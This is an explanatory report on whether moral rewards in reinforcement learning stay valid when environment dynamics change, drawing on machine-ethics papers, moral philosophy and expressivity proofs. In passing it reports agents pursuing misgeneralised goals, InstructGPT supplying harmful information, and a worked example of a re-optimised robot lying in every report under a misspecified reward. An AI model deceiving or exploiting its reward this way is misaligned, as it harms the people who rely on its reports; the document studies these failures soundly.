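# Whether a moral reward stays valid when environment dynamics change

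## Rewards, transition probabilities and what it means for a moral reward to be valid

Machine ethics is the study of how to make artificial agents behave ethically. Much of its recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns the behaviour that collects the most reward. A designer can therefore give the agent a moral reward, meaning one under which ethical behaviour collects more than the alternatives. But which behaviour collects the most also depends on how likely each action is to lead to each result. If those probabilities change, harmful behaviour can collect the most even though the moral reward has not changed.

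For example, a delivery robot might meet a bystander in a corridor. A completed delivery is worth 10. The robot can push past and deliver the parcel at once, but this injures the bystander with probability p, and an injury carries a penalty of 3. Or it can wait one step for the bystander to move on and then deliver safely. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so waiting is worth 9. If half of all pushes cause an injury (p = 0.5), pushing is worth 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 8.5 on average, and the robot waits. If the robot is instead trained on the same reward in a building with wider corridors, where only one push in five causes an injury (p = 0.2), pushing is worth 9.4, so the robot pushes every time and injures one in five of the bystanders it meets.

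The robot's choice switches at p = 1/3, where pushing and waiting are both worth 9. When p drops from just above that point to just below it, the robot goes from injuring nobody to injuring almost a third of the people it meets, even though the building has become safer.

### The parts of the problem

Researchers model situations like this one as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states (bystander ahead, path clear, parcel delivered) and a set of actions (push, wait, drive on). The transition probabilities P, also called the dynamics, give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. The reward function R gives the number that the agent receives at each step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards; the robot's is 0.9. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and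 action.

A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward that it collects on average, and the best policies are the ones with the highest value. The value of taking a single action a in state s is

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′, and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there. For the push this comes to p × 7 + (1 − p) × 10, or 10 − 3p. The transition probabilities are the weights in the sum, so new dynamics can change the result while R stays exactly as it was.

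The robot's reward depends on the state, the action and the next state, so the same push gets a reward of 10 if it hurts nobody and 7 if it hurts someone. Other rewards depend only on the state and action, R(s, a), or only on the state, R(s). A designer could get the robot's numbers from a reward on states by splitting "delivered" into "delivered, nobody hurt", with a reward of 10 on arrival, and "delivered, bystander hurt", with a reward of 7. Because rewards can be converted this way, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the choice of form usually makes little difference when modelling a single task.

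The choice between a reward on outcomes and a reward on actions matters once there is more than one environment. A designer can turn any reward on outcomes into a reward on actions by averaging over the outcomes, but Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two are equivalent only under the transition probabilities used for the averaging. Averaging at p = 0.5 gives the robot a flat reward of 8.5 for pushing. In the wider corridors, the flat reward is still 8.5, so the robot still waits, while the reward on outcomes makes pushing worth 9.4. The flat reward's apparent advantage here is luck. A designer who averaged at p = 0.2 would have set it to 9.4, and the robot would then keep pushing even in a building where half of all pushes injure someone. A flat reward contains a fixed estimate of the risk, which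 can be too high or too low when the environment changes.

### How designers write morality into a reward

Changing the reward is the most common way of using reinforcement learning for machine ethics. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed several dozen papers and sorted them by the part of the learning system each modifies. Twenty-two modify the reward function, and the next largest group, of eight papers, modifies the policy. Many designers add a moral reward to the rewards for profit or efficiency. Others treat ethics as a constraint, and some of them penalise unethical behaviour without giving any extra reward for ethical behaviour.

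In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) reconstruct the reasoning behind moral rewards as the view that moral good and evil are just further goals for a user to specify, so they can go into a separate reward function or into one overall reward. They call this reasoning sensible but very general. Among the challenges for agents trained on human feedback, they include that the moral behaviour such an agent learns cannot be reproduced in new environments.

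In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) added three moral rules to Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights off creatures. The agent must not kill harmless animals, harvest more than eight units of wood in an episode, or kill a hostile creature more than five tiles away. Each violation adds −10 to the game's own score. In one group of runs, they also multiplied the moral part of the reward by an ethical weight, which they varied from 0.1 to 10.

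Other designers calculate the weight. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes ethical embedding, in which the agent's reward is the task reward plus the ethical weight times the moral reward. The designer picks the smallest weight at which every policy that maximizes the sum also maximizes the moral reward alone. This guarantee holds only for one Markov decision process, and the weight it requires depends on the transition probabilities P, which are part of that process.

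All of these designs assume that a number can represent what matters morally. This is a case of the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that any goal or purpose can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that, on their reading of it, the hypothesis holds exactly when the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms. At least two are morally contentious. Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of prospects, which excludes values that someone finds impossible to compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a restriction that designers accept, often without noticing, whenever they write a reward. Continuity requires that if a prompt and harmless delivery is better than a late one, and a late one is better than a prompt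 delivery with an injury, then some risk of injury makes pushing exactly as good as waiting. For the robot, that risk is one in three. A designer who thinks that no risk of injury, however small, is worth a saved step rejects continuity, and no finite penalty expresses that view at every value of p.

Bowling and colleagues also define goals without any reference to the environment. On their account a goal is a set of preferences over possible histories and over gambles between histories, and the environment only settles which of these are available. This suggests a diagnosis of the robot. If its reward had matched the designer's preferences about every gamble between a prompt delivery and an injury, the change in P would have done no harm. The penalty of 3 was too small all along, and at p = 0.5 the error happened not to affect behaviour. (A designer who really does think a one-in-five risk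 of injury a fair price for one step will see no error at all.)

If the goal is one fixed policy, a designer can write a reward that stays valid when P changes. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes such a reward, which gives +1 for the action that the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. Following the policy then earns +1 at every step, wherever the actions lead, so it remains the best policy under any dynamics. However, the designer must already know the right action in every state. If the right action depends on the risks, the reward will keep favoring the old action after the risks change.

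### Three meanings of "valid"

Unless qualified, "valid" here means that the policies that earn the most reward in an environment are morally acceptable in that environment. The robot's reward is valid at p = 0.5 but invalid at p = 0.2, assuming it is wrong to injure a fifth of the people in a corridor to save one step.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar idea, in which the designer starts from a set of acceptable policies and looks for a reward to match. In the strict version, all acceptable policies must tie for the highest value and every other policy must have a lower value. In a looser version, acceptable policies may differ in value, provided that each is within some margin of the best and beats every unacceptable one. Validity as defined above is a weaker requirement than the strict version, because an acceptable policy may have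 a low value as long as no unacceptable policy has the highest value.

A stricter standard requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. Suppose the robot can also turn back with the parcel undelivered, which is worth 0. At p = 0.5, waiting is worth 9 and pushing 8.5. The best policy is acceptable, but the ranking puts injuring every second bystander far above failing to deliver a parcel. Training does not always find the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order. A robot that has not yet discovered that bystanders move on will compare pushing with turning back, and push. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the designer specifies only the best route, the specification does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start. Two rewards that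 rank all policies alike always agree on the best ones, but two rewards that agree on the best policies may rank the others differently.

A weaker requirement is that optimising the reward should lose little true value. Regret is the true value lost by following the policy that is best under the given reward, so measuring it requires a true reward for comparison. Suppose the penalty for an injury should be 10, not 3. At p = 0.5 the robot waits, which is also best under the true reward, so regret is zero. At p = 0.2 it pushes, which has a true value of 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8, compared with 9 for waiting, so regret is 1. At p = 0.3 regret is 2. Below p = 0.1 pushing is best under both rewards, so regret is zero. Skalse and Abate divide regret by the gap in value between the best and worst policies, so that the units of the reward do not matter. If turning back is the worst policy, the scaled regret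 at p = 0.2 is one ninth.

The robot injures one person in five, even though its loss is only one ninth. Regret is an average, so low regret is weak evidence of acceptable conduct wherever morality sets limits on particular acts. In the Craftax experiments, Singh and colleagues could not tell four training methods apart by average score and average number of violations, but the methods differed in their worst episodes. Among agents with about the same average score, those trained on a weighted sum of score and penalty averaged 2.20 violations in their worst tenth of episodes, while those trained to stay within a limit of one violation in every episode averaged 1.04.

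Any standard a designer adopts applies to one environment at a time. Skalse and Abate prove conditions under which two rewards have the same best policies, or rank all policies the same way, and they also prove a bound on regret. These results hold for a particular set of transition probabilities P and discount factor γ.

### Training afresh or keeping the old policy

An ethical failure in a new environment can come from the reward or from the policy, and the two are easy to confuse. A re-optimised agent trains from scratch in the new environment on the old reward. An agent with a frozen policy keeps using the policy it learned in the old environment, unchanged.

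If the robot that learned to wait at p = 0.5 moves to the wider corridors with a frozen policy, it keeps waiting and hurts nobody, even though the reward is no longer valid there. If a robot that learned to push at p = 0.2 moves to the narrow corridors with a frozen policy, it keeps pushing and injures every second person, even though the reward there favours waiting. A frozen policy's behaviour therefore doesn't show whether the reward is valid in the new environment, and testing that requires re-optimising the agent there.

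Goal misgeneralisation is a well-known type of failure in frozen policies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in an unfamiliar setting but pursue the wrong goal, such as an agent that still avoids obstacles but navigates to the wrong place. This happens because some feature of the training environment was correlated with the reward there but isn't elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a moral example. The language model InstructGPT was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it can be informative even when the information is harmful. Such failures can occur even when the designer specified the goal correctly, so they are not evidence that the reward was wrong.

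Tests of re-optimised agents are easiest to find in work on rewards learned from behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovered a reward in one grid world and optimised it in another with added barriers and "sticky" cells, where every action leaves the agent in place with probability 0.8. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) took a reward learned in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and added random wind; a policy trained on that reward performed well in the wind. Neither task has moral content, but a moral reward should be tested the same way.

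Systems that keep learning after deployment fall between the two cases. The robot enters the wider corridors with its old policy, so it waits at first. If it still occasionally pushes, it will learn that pushing yields 9.4 on average and stop waiting.

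## What different moral theories require to stay the same when the facts change

The moral theory behind a robot's reward determines whether the robot has gone wrong when it starts pushing past bystanders because pushing has become safer. If morality is about outcomes, and 3 is the right penalty for an injury, the robot is doing what it should. If there is a duty not to risk injuring strangers to save a step, the robot has begun to act wrongly. If morality is about character, the robot was never considerate, because it waited only while waiting gave it a higher reward.

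### Outcomes, acts and dispositions

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) applies an outcome-based theory and a duty-based theory to the same Markov decision process. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. If he waits two hours for the next delivery, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

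The utilitarian theory scores each death as −10 and weights each outcome by its probability. Stealing scores −5 and waiting scores −8.4, so Hal should steal. Under the duty-based theory, all that matters is whether a plan has any chance of breaking the law. Only stealing does, so Hal should wait.

Suppose the risk of waiting falls to 0.2 an hour and the risks of stealing stay the same. Waiting now scores −10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = −3.6, so the utilitarian advice switches from stealing to waiting, although a death counts for as much as before. The duty-based advice is to wait in both cases. A utilitarian would therefore not take a change in behaviour after a change in P as a sign that the reward has failed. Someone who believes in absolute duties wants certain acts ruled out in every environment, so they would take it as proof of failure if the agent began to do a forbidden act. A single reward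 cannot always rule out those acts in several environments, even when a separate reward for each environment could.

Whether an act breaks an absolute duty can still depend on P. Taking Carla's insulin is theft whatever happens next, but pushing past a bystander breaks the duty never to risk injury only if the push could injure someone. Under that duty, the robot must wait at p = 0.5, 0.2 and 0.001, and may push only when p is exactly zero.

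On a virtue-based view, a disposition such as honesty or consideration for others should stay the same, though it can lead to different acts. A considerate person waits behind a frail pedestrian but squeezes past a friend who waves them through. Until P changes, it may be impossible to tell an agent that waits out of consideration from one that waits because waiting earns a reward of 9.

### Cohen's argument for principles that rest on no facts

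In *Facts and principles*, G. A. Cohen (2003) argued that anyone who bases a moral principle on a fact is also committed to some principle that does not depend on any facts. He used "principle" to mean a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do, and "fact" to mean any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle.

His example is promising. Suppose someone believes that people ought to keep their promises, and gives as a reason the fact that people cannot pursue their projects unless others keep promises made to them. Cohen's argument then goes as follows:

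1. If the fact supports the principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation includes a further principle, which the person would still hold if the fact were false. In this case it is that people should help others pursue their projects. If promises turned out to be useless for anyone's projects, this reason for keeping them would disappear, but the principle of helping others would remain.
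3. The further principle may rest on a fact too, and then the same question comes up again. But the questions cannot go on forever, because nobody holds infinitely many principles, and a person who could never finish answering would not know why they held the principle they started with.

The chain therefore ends in a principle that rests on no fact. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, explains that Cohen's argument is about the logical structure of people's moral beliefs, not how people acquire them, which does require experience of the world. The argument's main target was John Rawls, who held that even the most basic principles of justice depend partly on general facts. Cohen replied that Rawls's method for choosing principles assumes that people are free and equal, and that this assumption either rests on no facts or follows from something that rests on none.

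Ypi (2012), in *Facts, Principles and the Third Man*, objects that Cohen's chain of explanations never ends. Cohen holds that a fact can support a principle only if something else explains why it does. Ypi argues that Cohen has no good reason to require this of facts but not of principles. If principles need the same kind of explanation, then "help others pursue their projects" needs another principle to explain it, and so on. Cohen could stop at a principle he calls intuitively obvious, but that principle would then be its own explanation, which he had ruled out.

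Johannsen (2016), in *Explanation and Justification*, replies that facts need a further principle because facts alone don't logically imply what anyone ought to do. For example, the fact that promises help people pursue their projects doesn't imply that people should keep their promises. Adding the principle that people should help others with their projects completes the argument, which then needs no further premise. One can still ask why someone believes the added principle, but Cohen's premises don't imply that this question always has an answer.

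This reply seems to rescue Cohen's claim about structure, but it doesn't show that any ultimate principle is correct. Ronzoni and Valentini (2008), in *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism*, object on similar grounds that Cohen describes how principles are arranged, while followers of Rawls want to know how to justify them. Johannsen also discusses an example from Robert Jubb. Someone who believes that all evil people should be killed, and that everyone under six feet tall is evil, will conclude that everyone under six feet should be killed. This reasoning has the structure Cohen describes, and the principle behind it holds whatever the facts are, but the principle is still terrible. Similarly, a reward can stay the same through every change in P and still be wrong.

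Johannsen argues that ultimate principles matter most in practice when facts change unexpectedly. Egalitarians have generally assumed that governments cannot change how natural abilities are distributed. Some think unequal ability is unfair in itself, and others think it is unfair only when it affects people's access to social goods such as income. While the assumption holds, both groups can support the same redistribution of social goods, so their policies would not reveal the disagreement. If genetic technology could raise people's abilities, the first group would have a reason to use it for the disadvantaged, and the second might not.

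### Rules that depend on circumstances

Under rule consequentialism, the right rules depend on the facts. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) defines it as the view that an act is permissible if the rules with the best consequences permit it. Act consequentialism judges each act by its own consequences. A rule against watering gardens, for example, might have the best consequences in a town with frequent droughts but only spoil gardens in a town where it rains every week. A rule consequentialist can support the rule in the first town and oppose it in the second without changing their values.

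Hooker's reasons for living by rules also depend on facts. People often don't know all their options or how likely each result is, and finding out can take more effort than it is worth. Someone who walks to work for months while calculating which of two cheap bicycles to buy loses more time than the better bicycle could save. People also miscalculate, especially in their own favour. If everyone knew that others would steal or break promises whenever they calculated that it was best, trust would collapse. These arguments would be weaker for agents that calculated quickly and without bias and could check each other's work.

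George Berkeley gave an early version of the view in 1712. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, he wrote that a rule should be designed to benefit everyone, but that people must then act directly on the rule. Anyone who does so will keep following it after the circumstances that justified it have gone, until somebody revises it.

In *From computational ethics to morality*, Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023) propose something similar in reinforcement learning terms. They model human life as a Markov decision process and identify "objective" ethics with the best policy for a given reward, such as the survival of humanity. On Cohen's account, the policy's instructions would be derived rules and the reward would be closer to an ultimate principle. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho suggest that differences in reward could explain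 why moral codes vary between cultures. Differences in P could also explain it, since two communities that value the same outcomes but face different risks may have different best policies.

### An analogy with rewards, and its limits

Cohen and Hooker's ideas apply to reward functions by analogy, though neither was writing about them. A designer gets the flat reward of 8.5 for pushing by averaging over outcomes at p = 0.5. The designer would justify that number by the fact that half of all pushes injure someone, and would explain why this matters by saying that a delivery is worth 10 and an injury subtracts 3. If the injury rate changes, 8.5 is no longer the right number, but the values of a delivery and an injury stay the same. A reward on outcomes therefore resembles an ultimate principle, while a reward on acts tuned to one environment resembles a rule derived from facts.

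However, some rewards on acts are not derived from outcomes. If a designer thinks lying is wrong in itself, the penalty for it need not be an average over its consequences, and there is no reason to change it when P changes. Pogge, in *Cohen to the Rescue*, distinguishes facts that a principle mentions from facts that must be true for the principle to apply, and suggests that Cohen would probably accept ultimate principles that mention facts. "If someone is in your way, wait" could be one of these. Knowing whether a reward on acts is ultimate requires knowing how the designer arrived at it.

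A reward on outcomes can also depend on facts. The designer may have set the penalty for "bystander hurt" at 3 because the people in the building are young and a knock usually leaves only a bruise. In a care home, the same outcome could mean a broken hip. The robot's model doesn't include anything after "bystander hurt", so a penalty that looks like a basic value may contain an estimate of what happens to people afterwards.

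Another difference is that the flat reward follows from P and the reward on outcomes by arithmetic alone. Cohen's "rules of regulation", which people adopt to govern their affairs, do not follow from principles of justice in this way. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) notes that, in Cohen's view, these rules can also serve values other than justice. Cohen was also willing to balance conflicting ultimate principles by intuition, whereas a designer who uses a single reward has to set the trade-offs between values in advance.

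### Dancy's holism about reasons

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy questions whether morality needs fixed principles at all. An earlier philosopher, W. D. Ross, thought that some features of an act, such as breaking a promise, always count against it, but that a more important duty can outweigh them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes Ross as believing in general principles about what counts for or against an act, but not about what to do overall.

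Dancy goes further with his holism about reasons, which holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against an act in another. Guests' pleasure is a reason to hold a party, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. In *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, Levine uses a case of adultery to illustrate the approach that Dancy rejects. Most moral philosophers would pick out features such as deceit, pleasure, love and freedom, and assume that each always counts in the same direction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, Dancy calls moral principles "at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not require".

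Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, replies that Dancy's examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. Crisp argues that it is hard to deny that causing an animal to suffer always counts against an act. If Crisp is right, Dancy's cases fit Cohen's account, because the reasons that change direction depend on facts and the ultimate reasons behind them stay the same. But Cohen's argument alone cannot settle the matter because, as Bertram notes, it assumes that people make moral judgements at least partly by applying general principles, which particularists such as Dancy deny.

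Holism is a problem for rewards that give each feature a fixed weight and add up the results, as the Craftax penalties of 10 per violation do. But R can depend on the whole state, so pleasure can raise the reward in one state and lower it in another, as long as the state includes whatever makes the difference. If the robot's states don't record whether a bystander has waved it through, the reward for pushing has to be the same with or without permission. The designer can set it to an average of the two cases, but that average will be wrong in a building where fewer people wave.

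### A proposal for stable dispositions

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers should aim for stable dispositions instead of reducing morality to a single reward. They say that a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages agents to exploit flaws in the measure, and that moral theories have no common scale for adding them up. They also argue that fixed rules work badly when situations are ambiguous or conditions change. They propose testing whether an agent's good behaviour persists when its incentives are reversed ("incentive-flip") or its partners change ("partner-swap"). An agent with a frozen policy would pass the incentive-flip test automatically because it no longer learns from rewards, so the test is informative only for agents that are still learning.

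The December 2025 paper is a proposal and reports no experiments of its own. It recommends that agents learn from imperfect moral examples, score each value separately, and draw on a wider range of ethical traditions. It also sketches a system in which a filter blocks forbidden acts before a second component chooses between a virtue-based policy and a utilitarian one.

Its most concrete suggestion comes from earlier work on affinity-based reinforcement learning. The designer writes a "virtue prior", a policy that displays the desired tendency. The agent then maximises its expected reward minus λL, where L is the mean squared difference between its own action probabilities and those of the virtue prior, and λ is the weight on that difference. In an experiment inspired by *Papers, Please*, a game about a border inspector, this method moved the agent towards the virtuous action at several probabilities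 of arrest. Ghasemi and Crowley caution that the setting was highly simplified, with only one agent, and that the results were sensitive to the choice of λ and virtue prior.

A calculation for the delivery robot suggests how stable such a disposition would be. Suppose that the virtue prior always waits, and that the robot pushes with probability x. L is then x², and the robot maximises

9 + (1 − 3p)x − λx².

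At p = 0.5 the best choice is x = 0, so the robot always waits. At p = 0.2 the best choice is x = 0.2/λ. If λ is 1, the re-optimised robot pushes past one bystander in five and injures one in 25, whereas under the original reward it injures one in five. Raising λ to 10 reduces the injuries to one in 250, but no finite λ reduces them to zero. The prior also makes the robot with λ = 1 wait half the time at p = 0, where pushing harms nobody.

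The robot in this calculation still maximises a single number. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether any of their methods can avoid turning ethical guidance back into one scalar reward, and suggest that if none can, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself.

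## Proofs about whether one written reward can serve several environments

If a designer already knows which behaviour is right in several environments, it is a mathematical question whether one reward can make that behaviour earn the most reward in all of them. Abel and colleagues study this question by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward Alice gives him. Alice has to turn her task into a reward function, and for some tasks she can't.

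### Tasks that no reward expresses

Alice can describe a task by listing the acceptable policies, by ranking policies, or by ranking trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For example, she could use a ranking of trajectories to approve of either reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or reaching a halfway point within twenty. A reward expresses a ranking of policies if the policies' values under that reward, measured from the start state, follow the same order. Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, which can depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on anything earlier.

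Some tasks have no suitable reward even in a single environment. In the main example from Abel and colleagues, the agent has the same two actions in each of two states, and it must take one action in one state and the other action in the other state, in either order. A moral version is a robot that settles two disputes between Ann and Ben, where fairness requires that each of them wins one. Suppose the first verdict doesn't affect what happens next. Let A1 and B1 be the rewards for deciding the first dispute for Ann or for Ben, and A2 and B2 the (discounted) rewards for the second. The two fair policies are worth A1 + B2 and B1 + A2, and the two unfair ones are worth A1 + A2 and B1 + B2. Each pair adds up to the same total, so the unfair policies cannot both be worse than both of the fair ones. Abel and colleagues show that their example has no suitable reward under any transition function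 P or discount factor γ.

The reward for the second verdict cannot depend on the first verdict. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express the task "always go in the same direction" on a grid when any direction is allowed.

Policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches also earn the same reward. A designer may care whether a robot that never meets children would be gentle with them, but the robot earns the same reward whether it would be gentle or rough. The difference matters once P changes and children appear, and the old environment will not have trained a frozen policy to treat them well.

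To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that expressed them, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

### Finding a reward with a linear program

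When a suitable reward exists, Abel and colleagues can find it efficiently. They first calculate how often each policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps:

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The value of the policy is then the sum of R(s, a) × ρ(s, a) over all states and actions. The transition probabilities affect only ρ, and the rewards are unknown numbers to solve for. Each requirement that one policy should beat another is therefore a linear inequality:

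Σ R(s, a) × ρ_good(s, a) ≥ Σ R(s, a) × ρ_bad(s, a) + ε.

Linear programming, a standard method for solving many such inequalities at once, finds the rewards that maximize the margin ε. If no positive margin is possible, no reward expresses the task.

Given a list of acceptable policies, Alice only needs to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. Any other unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it becomes the best policy, and it must become one of these neighbours along the way. The method runs in polynomial time if Alice can use any number as a reward. If she can use only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

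The same method extends to several environments that share their states and actions. Alice writes the inequalities for each environment with that environment's ρ, then solves them together for a single R. Any solution expresses the task in every environment on her list, and if there is no solution, no single reward does. For the delivery robot, waiting is best only if the injury penalty is above 2 at p = 0.5 and above 5 at p = 0.2, so a penalty of 6 works in both buildings. However, Alice needs to know every environment's transition probabilities in advance, and a solution may not express the task in an environment she left out.

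Her list of acceptable policies can itself depend on P. Abel and colleagues tested their method on the grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.35. They chose two very cautious policies as the acceptable ones. Next to the fire, both policies take a safe action that makes no progress, so the agent moves on only when it slips. Agents trained on the reward from the linear program quickly learned one of the two policies, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. If the agent never slipped, either cautious policy could leave it stuck beside the fire.

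### Two environments with opposite effects

A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments that share three states and two actions. From the start state, the agent moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, whichever action it takes. In the first environment, action 1 then keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it between states 1 and 2. In the second environment, these effects are swapped. The task in both is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2.

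The example has no moral content, but it can be told as a story about honesty. A robot reports by radio whether a door is open (state 1) or closed (state 2). Action 1 is to report "open" and action 2 is to report "closed", so the acceptable policies are the honest ones. An operator who cannot see the door has a button that switches it between open and closed. In the first building, the operator wants the door open and presses the button after every report of "closed". In the second, the operator wants the door closed and presses the button after every report of "open".

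Suppose the reward depends only on the state. In the first building, honest reports keep the door open, so honesty is the best policy if an open door earns more than a closed one, say 1 and −1. In the second building, honest reports keep the door closed, so a closed door must earn more for honesty to be the best policy. No reward on states can meet both conditions. If the designer uses the first building's reward in the second, a re-optimised robot will lie in every report, because lying keeps the door open.

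Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will be in. But their proof covers only rewards on states. They suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on actions, but give no example. In this example, rewarding the right action in each state solves the problem, as it does for any fixed policy. A robot that loses 1 point for every false report does best by reporting honestly in both buildings.

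An appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this to tasks with several right actions in a state. If the reward is 0 for any right action and −1 for a wrong one, the best policies are exactly those that always choose right actions, whatever P is. It also proves the converse, that under any reward each state has a set of best actions, and the best policies are exactly those that always choose from these sets.

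Together, these results rule out counterexamples among environments in which the agent has some chance of visiting every state, whatever it does. If a reward makes the acceptable policies the only best ones in one of these environments, then the acceptable policies are those that take a right action in every state. Rewarding those actions then works in all the other environments, as long as the right actions stay the same when P changes.

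### A tie between two duties

For some tasks, even richer rewards cannot rank all policies correctly. The following example was made for this report and is not a published result.

A porter robot runs one errand a day and then stops. With probability q it goes to the front desk, where a visitor asks a question and the robot should answer truthfully. Otherwise it goes to the waiting room, where it finds a lost purse and should hand it in. The designer ranks the policy that keeps both duties first and the policy that breaks both last, with the two policies that break only one duty tied in between.

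Let d1 be the reward that the robot loses by lying, and d2 the reward that it loses by keeping the purse. Compared with keeping both duties, a policy that breaks only the first loses q × d1 on average, and a policy that breaks only the second loses (1 − q) × d2. (Discounting shrinks both losses by the same factor.) The tie therefore requires

q × d1 = (1 − q) × d2.

If q = 1/2, then d1 = d2. If q = 2/3, then d2 = 2 × d1. Both equations hold only when d1 and d2 are zero, and then the robot gains nothing by keeping its duties. Some reward gives the right ranking at each value of q, but no single reward gives it at both. Letting the reward depend on the next state or the whole history would not help, because the robot's possible histories are the same at both values of q, and each history would still earn the same amount at both.

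Whether this matters depends on whether one wants the tie at both values of q. A consequentialist would not. If the robot answers twice as many questions as it finds purses, a policy of lying does harm twice as often as a policy of theft, so a consequentialist who thinks the two breaches equally harmful should rank it lower. The tie appeals more to someone who judges the character a policy expresses and thinks a liar is as bad as a thief, however often each gets the opportunity. A Kantian might say something similar about the principles an agent is prepared to act on.

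The duty-based theory from the case of Hal's insulin would rank the policies differently. If lying and keeping the purse were both illegal, doing both would be no worse than doing one. No reward can express that ranking, even at a single value of q, because the second breach would have to carry no penalty whichever duty the robot broke first.

If the designer only needs the best policy to be acceptable, any positive d1 and d2 work, because they make keeping both duties the best policy at every q between 0 and 1.

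### Preferences that give one reward for every environment

Alice's tasks are about policies, and what a policy leads to varies between environments. Bowling and colleagues avoid this by starting from preferences over gambles between histories. If these preferences satisfy five axioms, there is a reward r(t) for each step t, a discount factor γ(t) that may also depend on the step, and a utility u for each history, such that

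u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

and one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high. They have also checked the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker.

The equation contains no transition probabilities, so the same r ranks policies correctly in every environment with the same observations and actions. This is the strongest positive result available for written rewards, but the designer must have preferences about every gamble, including gambles that no present environment offers. Those preferences must also satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity (which rules out preferences that go in a circle), continuity and independence, along with a new axiom called temporal γ-indifference.

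The independence axiom requires that if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and a third result is better than the same gamble with B in place of A. The tie between the two duties violates this axiom. When q rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the robot faces more questions and fewer purses. If lying is worse than telling the truth and keeping the purse is worse than returning it, then under independence the liar's policy must become worse relative to the thief's, so the two policies cannot tie at both values of q.

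A common view about fairness also violates independence. If Ann and Ben have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, a designer may not mind who gets it but still prefer tossing a coin to giving it to Ann outright. Under independence, a coin toss between two equally good results is exactly as good as either. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out that, similarly, no Markov reward makes choosing at random with equal probabilities the only best policy.

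Bowling and colleagues show that limits on average harm also conflict with independence. Suppose the delivery robot may injure someone on at most one trip in ten, and that within this limit faster delivery is better. At p = 0.2, pushing exceeds the limit, so waiting is better. If half of the robot's trips go through empty corridors, pushing on the other half injures someone on one trip in ten overall. This meets the limit, so pushing is now better. Adding the same harmless trips to both options has reversed the preference between them, which independence forbids.

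Temporal γ-indifference requires that adding the same step t before each of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), whatever the histories are, and never reverses the preference. Being fair to Ann and Ben breaks this axiom, because a first verdict for Ann makes it better for Ben to win the second. Promises and debts of gratitude raise the same problem, since past events change what it is right to do now. Bowling and colleagues note that a richer state can resolve the problem. If the state records who won the first dispute, the reward for the second verdict can depend on that result.

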